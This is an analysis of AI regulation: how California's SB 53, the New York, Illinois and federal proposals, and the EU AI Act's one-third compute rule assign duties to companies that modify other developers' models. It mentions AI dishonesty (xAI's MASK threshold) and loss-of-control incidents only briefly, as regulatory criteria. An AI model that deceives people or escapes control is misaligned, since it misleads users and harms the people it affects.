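Another New York provision penalizes "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. Despite its broad wording, it probably doesn't extend the law to modifiers, because the law requires only large frontier developers to file and never defines a large frontier model. New York also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person was responsible for a harm. A base model's developer could use this to blame a modifier, even one with no duties under the act.

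DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of Illinois's third-party audits. For modifiers, the developer definition may be another exception. If Illinois's shorter version has nothing that matches "the person has used, or intends to use", a modifier there would have to argue that light fine-tuning doesn't count as having "trained" a frontier model. That argument is harder to make, because fine-tuning is a kind of training and is treated as training in the compute count. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that many of the Illinois act's main duties begin only in 2028, so companies have some time to work this out.

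The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained or begun training a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications. This could still be read to require that the entity doing the training be the one using the computing power. But the drafters could have copied California's explicit wording and left it out, and the bill's total includes the original training run. A company that fine-tunes model T is therefore more likely to be a frontier developer under this bill than under SB 53. Even the developer of model A might qualify in case 2, since it arguably "initiated the training of" a model that a stranger later trained past the threshold. SB 53 excludes that developer because it neither used nor intended to use 10^26 operations.

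The federal bill compensates with a narrower test for large developers. A company and its affiliates must together have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Airbnb's revenue would easily exceed the bill's $50 million minimum, but fine-tuning Qwen for customer service would account for very little of the $1 billion. The test is imperfect because the spending doesn't have to be on frontier models. A big retailer or bank that builds a lot of its own machine-learning software might reach $1 billion without developing a frontier model.

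This is close to the compromise Curl proposed for California, which would count all the compute behind a model but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Google and Microsoft would qualify and Airbnb wouldn't. Curl admits that this has its own ambiguities. The harder cases are probably companies like Harvey, whose whole business is AI but which may do little of what most people would call AI development. The FRONTIER Act uses a dollar figure instead of that judgement, but only for its upper tiers, so Airbnb could still be an ordinary frontier developer.

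Curl wrote that California's Department of Technology "can update this definition", but the department can only recommend changes. SB 53 directs it to aim for a definition that covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier". That aim would fit Curl's compromise and would be hard to reconcile with covering Airbnb.

### The cases on each reading

The table shows who becomes a frontier developer in California because of each model, assuming the companies have trained no other frontier models.

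| Case | Frontier model? | Own-compute reading | Inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: another company fine-tunes A with 10^22 | no | nobody | nobody |
| Another company fine-tunes T with 10^22 | yes | T's developer only, because of T itself | T's developer and the modifier |
| 2: another company adds 5×10^25 to A | yes | nobody | the newcomer |
| 3: A's own developer adds 5×10^25 | yes | A's developer | A's developer |

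The choice of reading doesn't affect Case 1, because the model stays well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the same company fine-tunes model T instead, the company itself uses only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Under the inherited-compute reading, it is still a frontier developer, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must write a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. This is the result Curl feared for Airbnb.

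On the own-compute reading, whoever modifies T has no duties, but T's developer still does. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so a large developer that releases T's weights has to consider how doing so could contribute to a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the developer must report an incident involving somebody else's modified copy. The reporting duty covers "its frontier models", and the developer could reasonably argue that the copy isn't one of them. The trade groups' amendment would have confirmed that it isn't.

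The modifier's obligations also change if it has trained a frontier model of its own. Once a company has qualified as a frontier developer through one model, it must publish a transparency report before deploying any "new frontier model", and SB 53 doesn't repeat the own-compute condition for that requirement. A leading AI company that fine-tuned T with 10^22 operations and released the result as a new model would therefore have to publish a report, while Airbnb would not if it did the same. So the own-compute reading already achieves part of Curl's compromise, but it doesn't cover companies like Cursor unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves.

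Cases 2 and 3 are where the own-compute reading looks worst. The finished models are equivalent. In case 3, one company used all 1.1×10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. In case 2, the original developer used 6×10^25 and the newcomer 5×10^25, so there is a frontier model but no frontier developer. As a result, nobody in case 2 has to:

- publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it;
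- report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model, as far as SB 53 is concerned;
- give safety staff the act's special protection against retaliation, or notice of their rights under it.

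If the newcomer has more than $500 million in revenue, it also avoids several duties that a developer of the same size would have in case 3. It doesn't need a framework, a published summary of its risk assessments, regular confidential reports on risks from internal use or an anonymous channel for staff concerns. California's general whistleblower law applies in both cases.

The inherited-compute reading would close this gap, but small companies would face little enforcement. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A newcomer with $100 million in revenue would have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but the Attorney General couldn't seek a penalty under the act if it did neither. The company's staff could still sue over retaliation. A small company controlled by a large one may itself count as large,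 and so face penalties, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so an outsider could alert the state to a problem with the model in case 2. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Some incidents might not qualify, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from "a frontier developer's" development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. If the newcomer's model helped someone build a biological weapon, the harm might not count as the result of a catastrophic risk, because no frontier developer was involved. A loss of control that killed someone would still count, because that part of the definition of a critical safety incident requires only a frontier model.

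## The European Union's one-third rule for companies that modify a model

In case 2, a newcomer adds 5×10^25 operations to model A. On the stronger reading of California's law, nobody is responsible for the result, but under the European Commission's guidelines the newcomer is. The European test is based on the ratio of the modification's compute to the original training compute, so a modifier can acquire duties while using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

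### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it in the EU under their own name. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has arguably developed something, but the Act's articles don't specify when that makes it a provider. Two recitals, explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles, give partial guidance. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. For example, a modifier could add information about its changes and new training data to the existing technical documentation.

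Recitals guide courts in interpreting an EU law but create no duties of their own, and neither of these defines the point at which a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 threshold, define that point. The Commission draws on the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". It concludes that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

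A significant change in any one of the three meets the legal test, but a company planning a training run can't easily tell in advance whether the change will be significant. The Commission therefore adds an indicative criterion, that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the base model took B operations to train and the modification takes m, the modifier is presumptively a provider when m > B/3. For ordinary further training, the formula C ≈ 6ND converts this threshold into tokens. A base model with N active parameters and D training tokens took about 6ND operations, and training all of it on d new tokens takes about 6Nd. The 6N cancels, so a company exceeds the threshold when d > D/3, meaning it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For model A, the threshold is about 6.7 trillion tokens, far more than most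 companies have of their own.

This shortcut doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts during training also takes compute, and it is not always clear whether that compute counts. If the model has systemic risk, the guidelines count cumulative compute, which covers nearly everything that contributed to its capabilities. For other models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A company modifying one of these other models could argue that generating attempts contributes only indirectly. If the Commission accepted that argument, a long run of reinforcement learning might stay below the one-third threshold because most of its compute went into generating attempts.

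### When the base model's compute is unknown

A modifier often can't calculate a third of B because the developer hasn't published B. If the modifier can't be expected to know B and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

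| Base model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary model, 10^24 | 3.3×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| ordinary model, 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| model A, 6×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| model T, 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |

A company that doesn't know how much compute the original model took faces a lower threshold for modifications, by a factor of 6 for model A and 20 for model T. The threshold is lower because each fallback figure is a third of the smallest amount of training compute that normally puts a model in its tier, and most models in the tier took more. The exceptions are models that the Commission places in a tier even though they took less compute than the tier's threshold.

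Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 operations to modify model A. It counts as a provider if it can't find out how much compute A's developer used to train the model, but not if it can, although the finished model is the same. This rule can be defended as caution, and it gives modifiers a reason to look for the number, but they may have no way to get it. The European Commission's Q&A on the guidelines lists computational resources among the things a developer must document for the authorities. The list for companies that build on the model includes matters such as architecture, parameters and training data, but not compute. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must also report its compute estimate to the Commission, to two significant figures. So the Commission will sometimes have the number that a modifier is missing, and A's developer could raise the threshold sixfold for every modifier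 of A by publishing its figure.

It is also unclear how hard a modifier must try before it "cannot" estimate the original model's compute. A modifier can't tell from Model A's weights how many tokens its developer used, but it might be able to use an outside estimate, such as Epoch AI's, which the guidelines don't rule out. If the Commission's usual 30% margin applies to a modifier's estimate of someone else's model, an acceptable estimate of A's compute could be between about 4.6×10^25 and 8.6×10^25. The one-third threshold would then fall between 1.5×10^25 and 2.9×10^25, so a company planning a run of 2×10^25 could be above or below it.

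The modifier must at least know whether the base model has systemic risk, because that determines which fallback applies. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should help with the larger models.

### What a modifier owes

If the base model is an ordinary one, the duties are fairly light. The modifier must:

- write technical documentation on the modification and keep it up to date;
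- give companies that build the model into their products the information they need about the modification;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, as regards the data it added;
- publish a summary of that data.

A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the modified model has no systemic risk, a modifier that releases it under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and basic information public is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. The modifier must still provide the copyright policy and the summary.

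The one-third rule applies only if the modified model is still general-purpose and the company places it on the EU market. If the extra training leaves a model able only to transcribe speech, for example, the modifier has no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute it used. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market even if the company uses it only internally, as long as the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

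The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified model keeps the base model's advanced capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold. Notifications go through the online platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's policy page for companies, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The modifier must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open-source licence no longer exempts it from any of its duties.

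The Commission's questions and answers are a little misleading on this point. They describe the duties after a significant modification as documenting the changes and the new training data, with no exception for systemic risk. That fits the ordinary duties in Article 53, but it doesn't make sense for the safety duties in Article 55, because nobody can test the reinforcement learning in case 2 for dangerous capabilities separately from the model it produced. The guidelines say the modifier must comply with the obligations for systemic-risk providers, without limiting them to the modification.

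A modifier can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's commentary, calls this procedure a key contribution of the final guidelines. The modifier has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced models, or presents no systemic risk for some other reason. Since the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, the modifier of an older base model may have a good case. The modifier's own safeguards don't help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The modifier's duties continue while the Commission decides.

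Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that becomes the provider of a modified version and first markets it on or after 2 August 2025 probably can't use that extension, because its model is new. It may therefore have to document changes to a base model that has no documentation yet.

### Cases 1 and 2, and the same additions to model T

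| Case | Addition as a share of the base | Provider, if the base's compute is known? | Provider, if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: another company fine-tunes A with 10^22 | 0.02% | no | no |
| 2: another company adds 5×10^25 to A | 83% | yes, with systemic-risk duties | yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Another company fine-tunes T with 10^22 | 0.005% | no | no |
| Another company adds 5×10^25 to T | 25% | no | yes, with systemic-risk duties |

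The company in Case 1 would have to do 2,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach a third of A's compute, and over 300 times as much to reach the fallback figure. Its size makes no difference, because the rule has no revenue test. If Airbnb lightly fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, that doesn't make it a provider, however much total compute went into the model.

The newcomer in case 2 is well above the one-third threshold on either figure. Because training Model A took more than 10^25 operations, the newcomer owes the full set of systemic-risk duties for its version, even if it is a start-up. A's developer remains responsible for the original.

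The guidelines apply a different rule to further training by model A's own developer, as in case 3. In case 4, each company uses 25% of model A's original compute, which is less than a third. This raises the question of whether successive changes are added together. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, advises companies that modify models to track their changes continuously in case they are.

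### A small addition that takes a model past 10^25

The rule works worst for base models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a base model with 9×10^24 operations and another adds 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25. The finished model is then above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but it is unclear which company is responsible for it.

Under the indicative criterion, the modifier does not have the duties for a systemic-risk model, because it added less than 3×10^24 operations, a third of the original model's 9×10^24. The original developer does not have them either, because it placed a model with only 9×10^24 operations on the market, and the guidelines treat later development as part of the same model only if the original provider does the work or has it done on its behalf. Yet the finished model meets the presumption of systemic risk, because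 the Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights towards a model's cumulative total. The Act assigns the duties for such a model to "its provider", but under this criterion the finished model has no provider to carry them out.

The Commission could still rely on the legal test and argue that the modifier significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the model now exceeds 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes such risk. But 22% more compute may not change a model's behavior much, and the presumption applies to the finished model without measuring how much the modifier changed it. The Commission would probably need other evidence, such as test results showing new dangerous capabilities. Without it, the best reading of the text is that nobody has systemic-risk duties for this model.

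The gap is fairly narrow. An addition of at most B/3 brings the total to at most 4B/3, which exceeds 10^25 only if B is above 7.5×10^24. So only base models between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations can be pushed past 10^25 in one step without the modifier becoming a provider. If the company had added 4×10^24 instead, it would have been a provider, and the Act's presumption would have applied to its total of 1.3×10^25. The guidelines don't mention this route in their section on systemic-risk modifiers, which covers only base models already classified as having systemic risk, but it follows from the Act itself.

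The answer is also reversed if the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute. The fallback threshold for an ordinary model is 3.3×10^22, and the company's 2×10^24 is 60 times that, so the company is a provider. Its model's total compute is over 10^25, but the company can't calculate that total without the base model's figure.

### How the rule changed between April and July 2025

The Commission originally meant to cover this case. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set out its first ideas in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed thresholds for modifiers rather than a fraction of the base model's compute.

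| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Ordinary duties for a modifier | addition above about 3×10^21 | addition above a third of the base's compute |
| Systemic-risk duties, if the base already has systemic risk | addition above about 3×10^24 | addition above a third of the base's compute |
| Systemic-risk duties, if it doesn't | base plus addition above 10^25, if the modifier knows or should know the base's compute | no separate clause |
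| Base's compute unknown | makes no difference to the fixed lines | fixed lines of 3.3×10^22 or 3.3×10^24 |

The fourth row covers the 9×10^24 model. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model's systemic risks, since it was below the threshold, so the company that pushed it over should do so. That reasoning applies equally to the July text, but the Commission dropped the clause without explanation. The April text also excused a modifier from this duty if it couldn't have known the base model's compute, whereas under the July text the same lack of knowledge could turn a modifier into a provider.

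The April draft's line for ordinary duties was very low for large models. At 3 trillion operations per token, a company fine-tuning model A would have reached it after about 1.1 billion tokens. The company in case 1, which used 3.3 billion tokens, would have been presumed a provider with duties limited to its modification. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of its largest Llama 3 model took about 100 times the operations needed to reach that line. A company that modified that model in the same way today would have no provider duties.

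The AI Office nevertheless expected "few" modifications to meet the lower threshold and "few or no" modifications to meet the higher one. It also assumed that no modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. Its expectation for the lower threshold looks doubtful for models the size of A. In the July text, the Commission also predicted that few modifications would qualify, which was more plausible because the threshold was much higher. The Commission did not give a number or name a modified model that it expected to qualify in either document.

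The wording also became softer. Under the April text, a modifier above the threshold "should be presumed" to be the provider, while the July criterion is only indicative. The European Commission consulted from 22 April to 22 May and gathered input from "hundreds of stakeholders", according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission credits the responses in general terms but doesn't say which respondents, if any, argued for a fraction. It does explain the move from 10^22 to 10^23. The smaller models among its original reference examples came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, and the Commission decided that they didn't represent what the Act should cover.

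The rule exempts most companies that modify a model. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explained that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The guidelines cover large modifications because they probably use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and may alter properties that regulators and customers need to know about. If the base model has systemic risk, its developer also can't reasonably foresee what such a large change will do.

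### Larger base models and cheap changes

Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, a company can use more compute to modify a larger model without taking on any duties. It could add 6.6×10^25 operations to model T and stay under the threshold. That is more than the entire training of model A, yet a company that trained model A from scratch would have every systemic-risk duty. The same change to model T would have been about 22 times the April draft's fixed threshold of 3×10^24 operations.

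The Commission replies that a fixed threshold would treat models unequally. Training on a given amount of new data takes more compute if the model has more parameters, so under a fixed threshold the same training might make someone a provider if they modify a large model but not if they modify a small one. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute removes that difference. The Commission particularly didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models, which have lower thresholds under this rule but also take less compute to modify.

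This is right about parameters, but the base model's compute also depends on how much data its developer used, which the reply doesn't address. The guidelines' annex lists two language models of similar size, one with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the other with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A modifier can train the first on 6 trillion new tokens before reaching one third of the original compute, and the second on 12 trillion. This difference is justified only if a model trained on twice as much data needs twice as much new data to change significantly, and the Commission doesn't argue that it does.

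Treating modifiers equally is also different from controlling risk. A fraction makes some sense as a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. But if the concern is how much capability a company has added to a model that was already among the most advanced, an extra 6.6×10^25 operations on model T seems more worrying than 2.1×10^25 on model A, and only the change to model A exceeds the one-third threshold.

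The opposite complaint is that the one-third criterion would never catch important changes that take little compute, such as removing a model's safeguards. The Commission has two answers. First, the criterion is only indicative and the legal test is whether the change is significant, so the Commission can in principle treat someone who makes a dangerous modification with little compute as a new provider. Second, its argument that the original developers can't foresee the effects of very large modifications suggests that they should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would then have to consider in its own risk assessment that other people will try to remove the safeguards.

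The second answer is stronger, but it works only for models above 10^25 operations, because developers of ordinary models owe no systemic-risk assessment. The first conflicts with the European Commission's public questions and answers, where the Commission tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this advice and then faced an investigation over a small fine-tune would have reason to feel misled.

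### A modification several times the size of the base

At least one company has far exceeded the one-third threshold. In March 2026, Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson put Moonshot's share of the total compute at roughly 25%. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* also reports that Cursor's own training made up the other three-quarters.

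By those figures, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the one-third threshold. Robinson's figures are rough, and he may not have counted compute in the Commission's way. Even if much of the work was reinforcement learning and the attempts didn't count, Cursor would still meet the criterion if more than a ninth of its own compute counted.

Cursor would still have to offer a general-purpose model on the EU market to be a provider. It could argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The AI Office's April draft gave a model trained only on code as an example for which that argument might succeed. The Commission left the example out in July and added a note that "text" includes code. The argument is also harder to make for Composer 2, which started from a general model and may have kept many of its other abilities.

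Composer 2 might even count as a model with systemic risk. If Cursor's training accounts for three-quarters of the total compute, the total is four times that of the base model, Kimi K2.5. It would then pass 10^25 operations if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5×10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so it would have reached that level with about 13 trillion training tokens, a normal amount for a large recent model. Cursor, one of the companies that Curl feared would escape California's law, could therefore be subject to the EU's heaviest duties.

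This shows that a company can use more compute than a base model's developer did without training a model from scratch, though it doesn't show that modifications on this scale are common. The Commission called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expected modifiers to use more compute over time.

### Legal force and enforcement in late 2026

The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A court could decide that a third is too high, too low or the wrong kind of test. The guidelines still matter a lot in practice, because the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will base its enforcement on them. EU courts also generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it hasn't, which gives some protection to a modifier who stays under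 a third. However, the Commission has also promised to assess each case individually.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two applies, so a modifier with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. In California, a frontier developer of that size would face no civil penalty under SB 53.

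Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent to providers on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other people's models. Detailed procedures for model evaluations and fines were in draft when Digital Watch published *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

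The enforcement made public so far has concerned the original developers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was about incidents at AI labs, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents. There is no publicly known case in which the Commission has treated a company that modified a model as a provider, or decided that it wasn't one.

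Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including their compute, and they want the EU to be able to check these declarations. The one-third rule is especially vulnerable because it compares two compute figures, and a modifier can fall below the threshold by understating its own compute or overestimating the base model's.

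The July 2025 text is still the version of the guidelines that the European Commission offers for download. The Commission has promised to review them when experience or technology makes that necessary, but has set no date. Pressure for change has centred on the 10^25 threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

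If that threshold rose to 10^26, model A would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. The newcomer in case 2 would still owe the systemic-risk duties, since its total of 1.1×10^26 would be just over the new threshold. But unless the Commission also changed the fallback figures, a company that didn't know A's compute would become a provider at 3.3×10^22 instead of 3.3×10^24, because A would now be an ordinary model. A change meant to relieve developers would therefore make such a company a provider at a hundredth of the compute, though usually with only the lighter duties.

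## New versions released by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. If model A's developer adds 5×10^25 operations, as in case 3, the EU and California both hold that developer responsible, but they classify the result differently. The European Commission treats it as the same model at a later stage. Under SB 53, it may be a new frontier model or a modified version that needs its own report.

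### One model from pre-training onwards

Under the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models should manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, so the European Commission had to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It found this difficult because a provider may develop a model through distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the weights with less numerical precision). The Commission's guidelines therefore define a model broadly. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

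Work that another company does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. If A's developer hired a contractor to do the reinforcement learning in case 3, there would still be one model and one provider. SB 53 has no similar phrase covering work done on a developer's behalf. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company is surely "using" computing power, but one that paid someone else to run the whole job could argue that the contractor had used it. That argument looks weak, but the text doesn't rule it out.

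The guidelines don't limit how much a model can change and still count as the same model. Presumably only another large pre-training run starts a new one. Continued pre-training is harder to classify. If A's developer trained it on another 20 trillion tokens, the run would be as big as the original and serve much the same purpose. But it would start from A's existing weights, and the guidelines count all the provider's development "downstream" of the first run as part of the existing model. The result is therefore probably still model A, although an outsider doing the same training would use three times the compute that normally makes a modifier a provider.

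Because the model never formally ends while it is in use, the provider has to keep its paperwork current:

- It must update the technical documentation throughout the model's life.
- Its copyright policy must cover the data it uses for later training.
- It must publish a summary of the training content, and the guidelines leave a separate template to specify when that summary needs updating.
- If the model has systemic risk, it must assess and reduce the risks continuously, with fuller work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle".

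The guidelines don't list those key decisions, but releasing a much more capable version is surely one.

A provider whose model starts below 10^25 operations must also keep monitoring its compute, and notify the Commission if later training will take the model past that threshold. This closes the gap that can open when an outside modifier takes a base model from just below 10^25 to above it. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, and a long run of reinforcement learning could easily change them.

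Under the single-model rule, the transitional period for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 may also cover their later versions. If the developer of such a model trains the same weights further and releases the result in 2026, the guidelines' reasoning suggests that it is still the old model and keeps the 2027 deadline. Anyone else who modified the model probably couldn't use that deadline.

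### When a provider must update its risk report

The guidelines' section on the lifecycle doesn't say how large a change has to be before a provider must redo its risk assessment. More detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of measures that providers can adopt to comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how one company applies the Code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable no longer holds. It gives three examples:

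- the model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training";
- the way people use the model, or OpenAI's integration of it into other systems, materially increases the risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

The amount of compute used to change a model doesn't affect whether an update is required. Even a little training could require one if it made the model much more dangerous, while extensive training that only improved the model's French might not. Two of the three examples don't require any change to the weights.

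OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

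### "A substantially modified version" in California

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Giving a version to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can have them test an update before it publishes the report.

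A smaller frontier developer's report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did under its safety framework. Either developer can include this information in a system card, the longer document that AI companies often publish alongside a model.

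SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The digest at the head of the bill mentions an earlier California statute that requires developers to document their training data again for each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system, but SB 53 doesn't refer to that statute for a definition. The Department of Technology's yearly review may not provide one either, since this phrase isn't among the definitions it must reconsider.

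Instead, each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified versions, but they don't have to write a framework and so don't have to state a criterion.

Letting companies set their own criterion has some advantages, because they know their models best and a fixed definition could soon become outdated. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since a vague criterion is harder to breach than a precise one. The main check is that a developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework, so it can't quietly loosen the criterion later.

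New York probably also requires a report for substantially modified versions, since the overhaul aligned its act with California's. A developer releasing an update there would need to check the amended act's wording, because *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) covers the text legislators passed in June 2025, before the overhaul. If the amended act includes the phrase "substantially modified", New York's financial regulator might be able to define it by rule.

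### The criteria that developers have published

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of 17 April, comes closest to a definition. It requires a new assessment of a later model version's dangerous capabilities if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable. Google uses the same two conditions to decide whether there has been a "substantial modification".

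To apply this test, Google examines candidate versions when it finishes a round of post-training. It considers each version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may then run a reduced set of safety tests to confirm that the version is still below the capability levels at which Google expects severe harm to become possible. Its example of a gain that matters is reaching one of those levels when the previous version hadn't.

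The test is rather narrow because both conditions must hold. A version that writes much better code but stays well below Google's danger levels might not count as a substantial modification. It seems that a version with weaker safeguards and no new capabilities wouldn't count either, even though its risk had gone up. SB 53's phrase "substantially modified" doesn't refer to risk, so a court might decide that it covers a greatly improved version regardless of Google's framework. Google could answer that the act leaves that decision to large developers.

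OpenAI's framework is less specific about California. It is the company's official framework under SB 53, and it treats the EU's model reports and California's transparency reports as the same document. But its triggers for updating a report apply only to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and it gives no separate test for a substantially modified version. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

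The European triggers are an imperfect substitute for a Californian test. They can require an update even when the model has not changed, for example after a serious incident. They also include exceptions that SB 53 lacks. If OpenAI deployed a substantially modified version in California three weeks before releasing a stronger model, SB 53 would still require a report on the modified version.

xAI has changed its approach. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with SB 53 and set numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits show whether xAI can release a version, but not whether that version differs much from the last one.

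In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It says it "may" also run smaller evaluations after it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when new uses or integrations materially increase risk, or when the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. This list is very close to OpenAI's, and xAI cites the Code of Practice elsewhere in the document. The framework has no test for a substantially modified version. Google's second condition also resembles OpenAI's European trigger. Companies therefore seem to be filling the gap in California's law with ideas from the EU's Code.

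Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for SB 53, outlines the risks, capability tiers and security measures that the framework covers, but gives no criterion for modified versions. The announcement also calls for a federal law under which developers would update their documentation "if models are substantially modified", without defining the phrase. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to reviewing its policy at least once a year, but that schedule doesn't determine which versions of a model need a report.

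Companies more often set a timetable for evaluating their models than a test of how much a model has changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research organisation's comparison of twelve companies, found that nine had policies on when or how often to evaluate their models. The exceptions were xAI, Cohere and Nvidia, and xAI has since added a yearly assessment.

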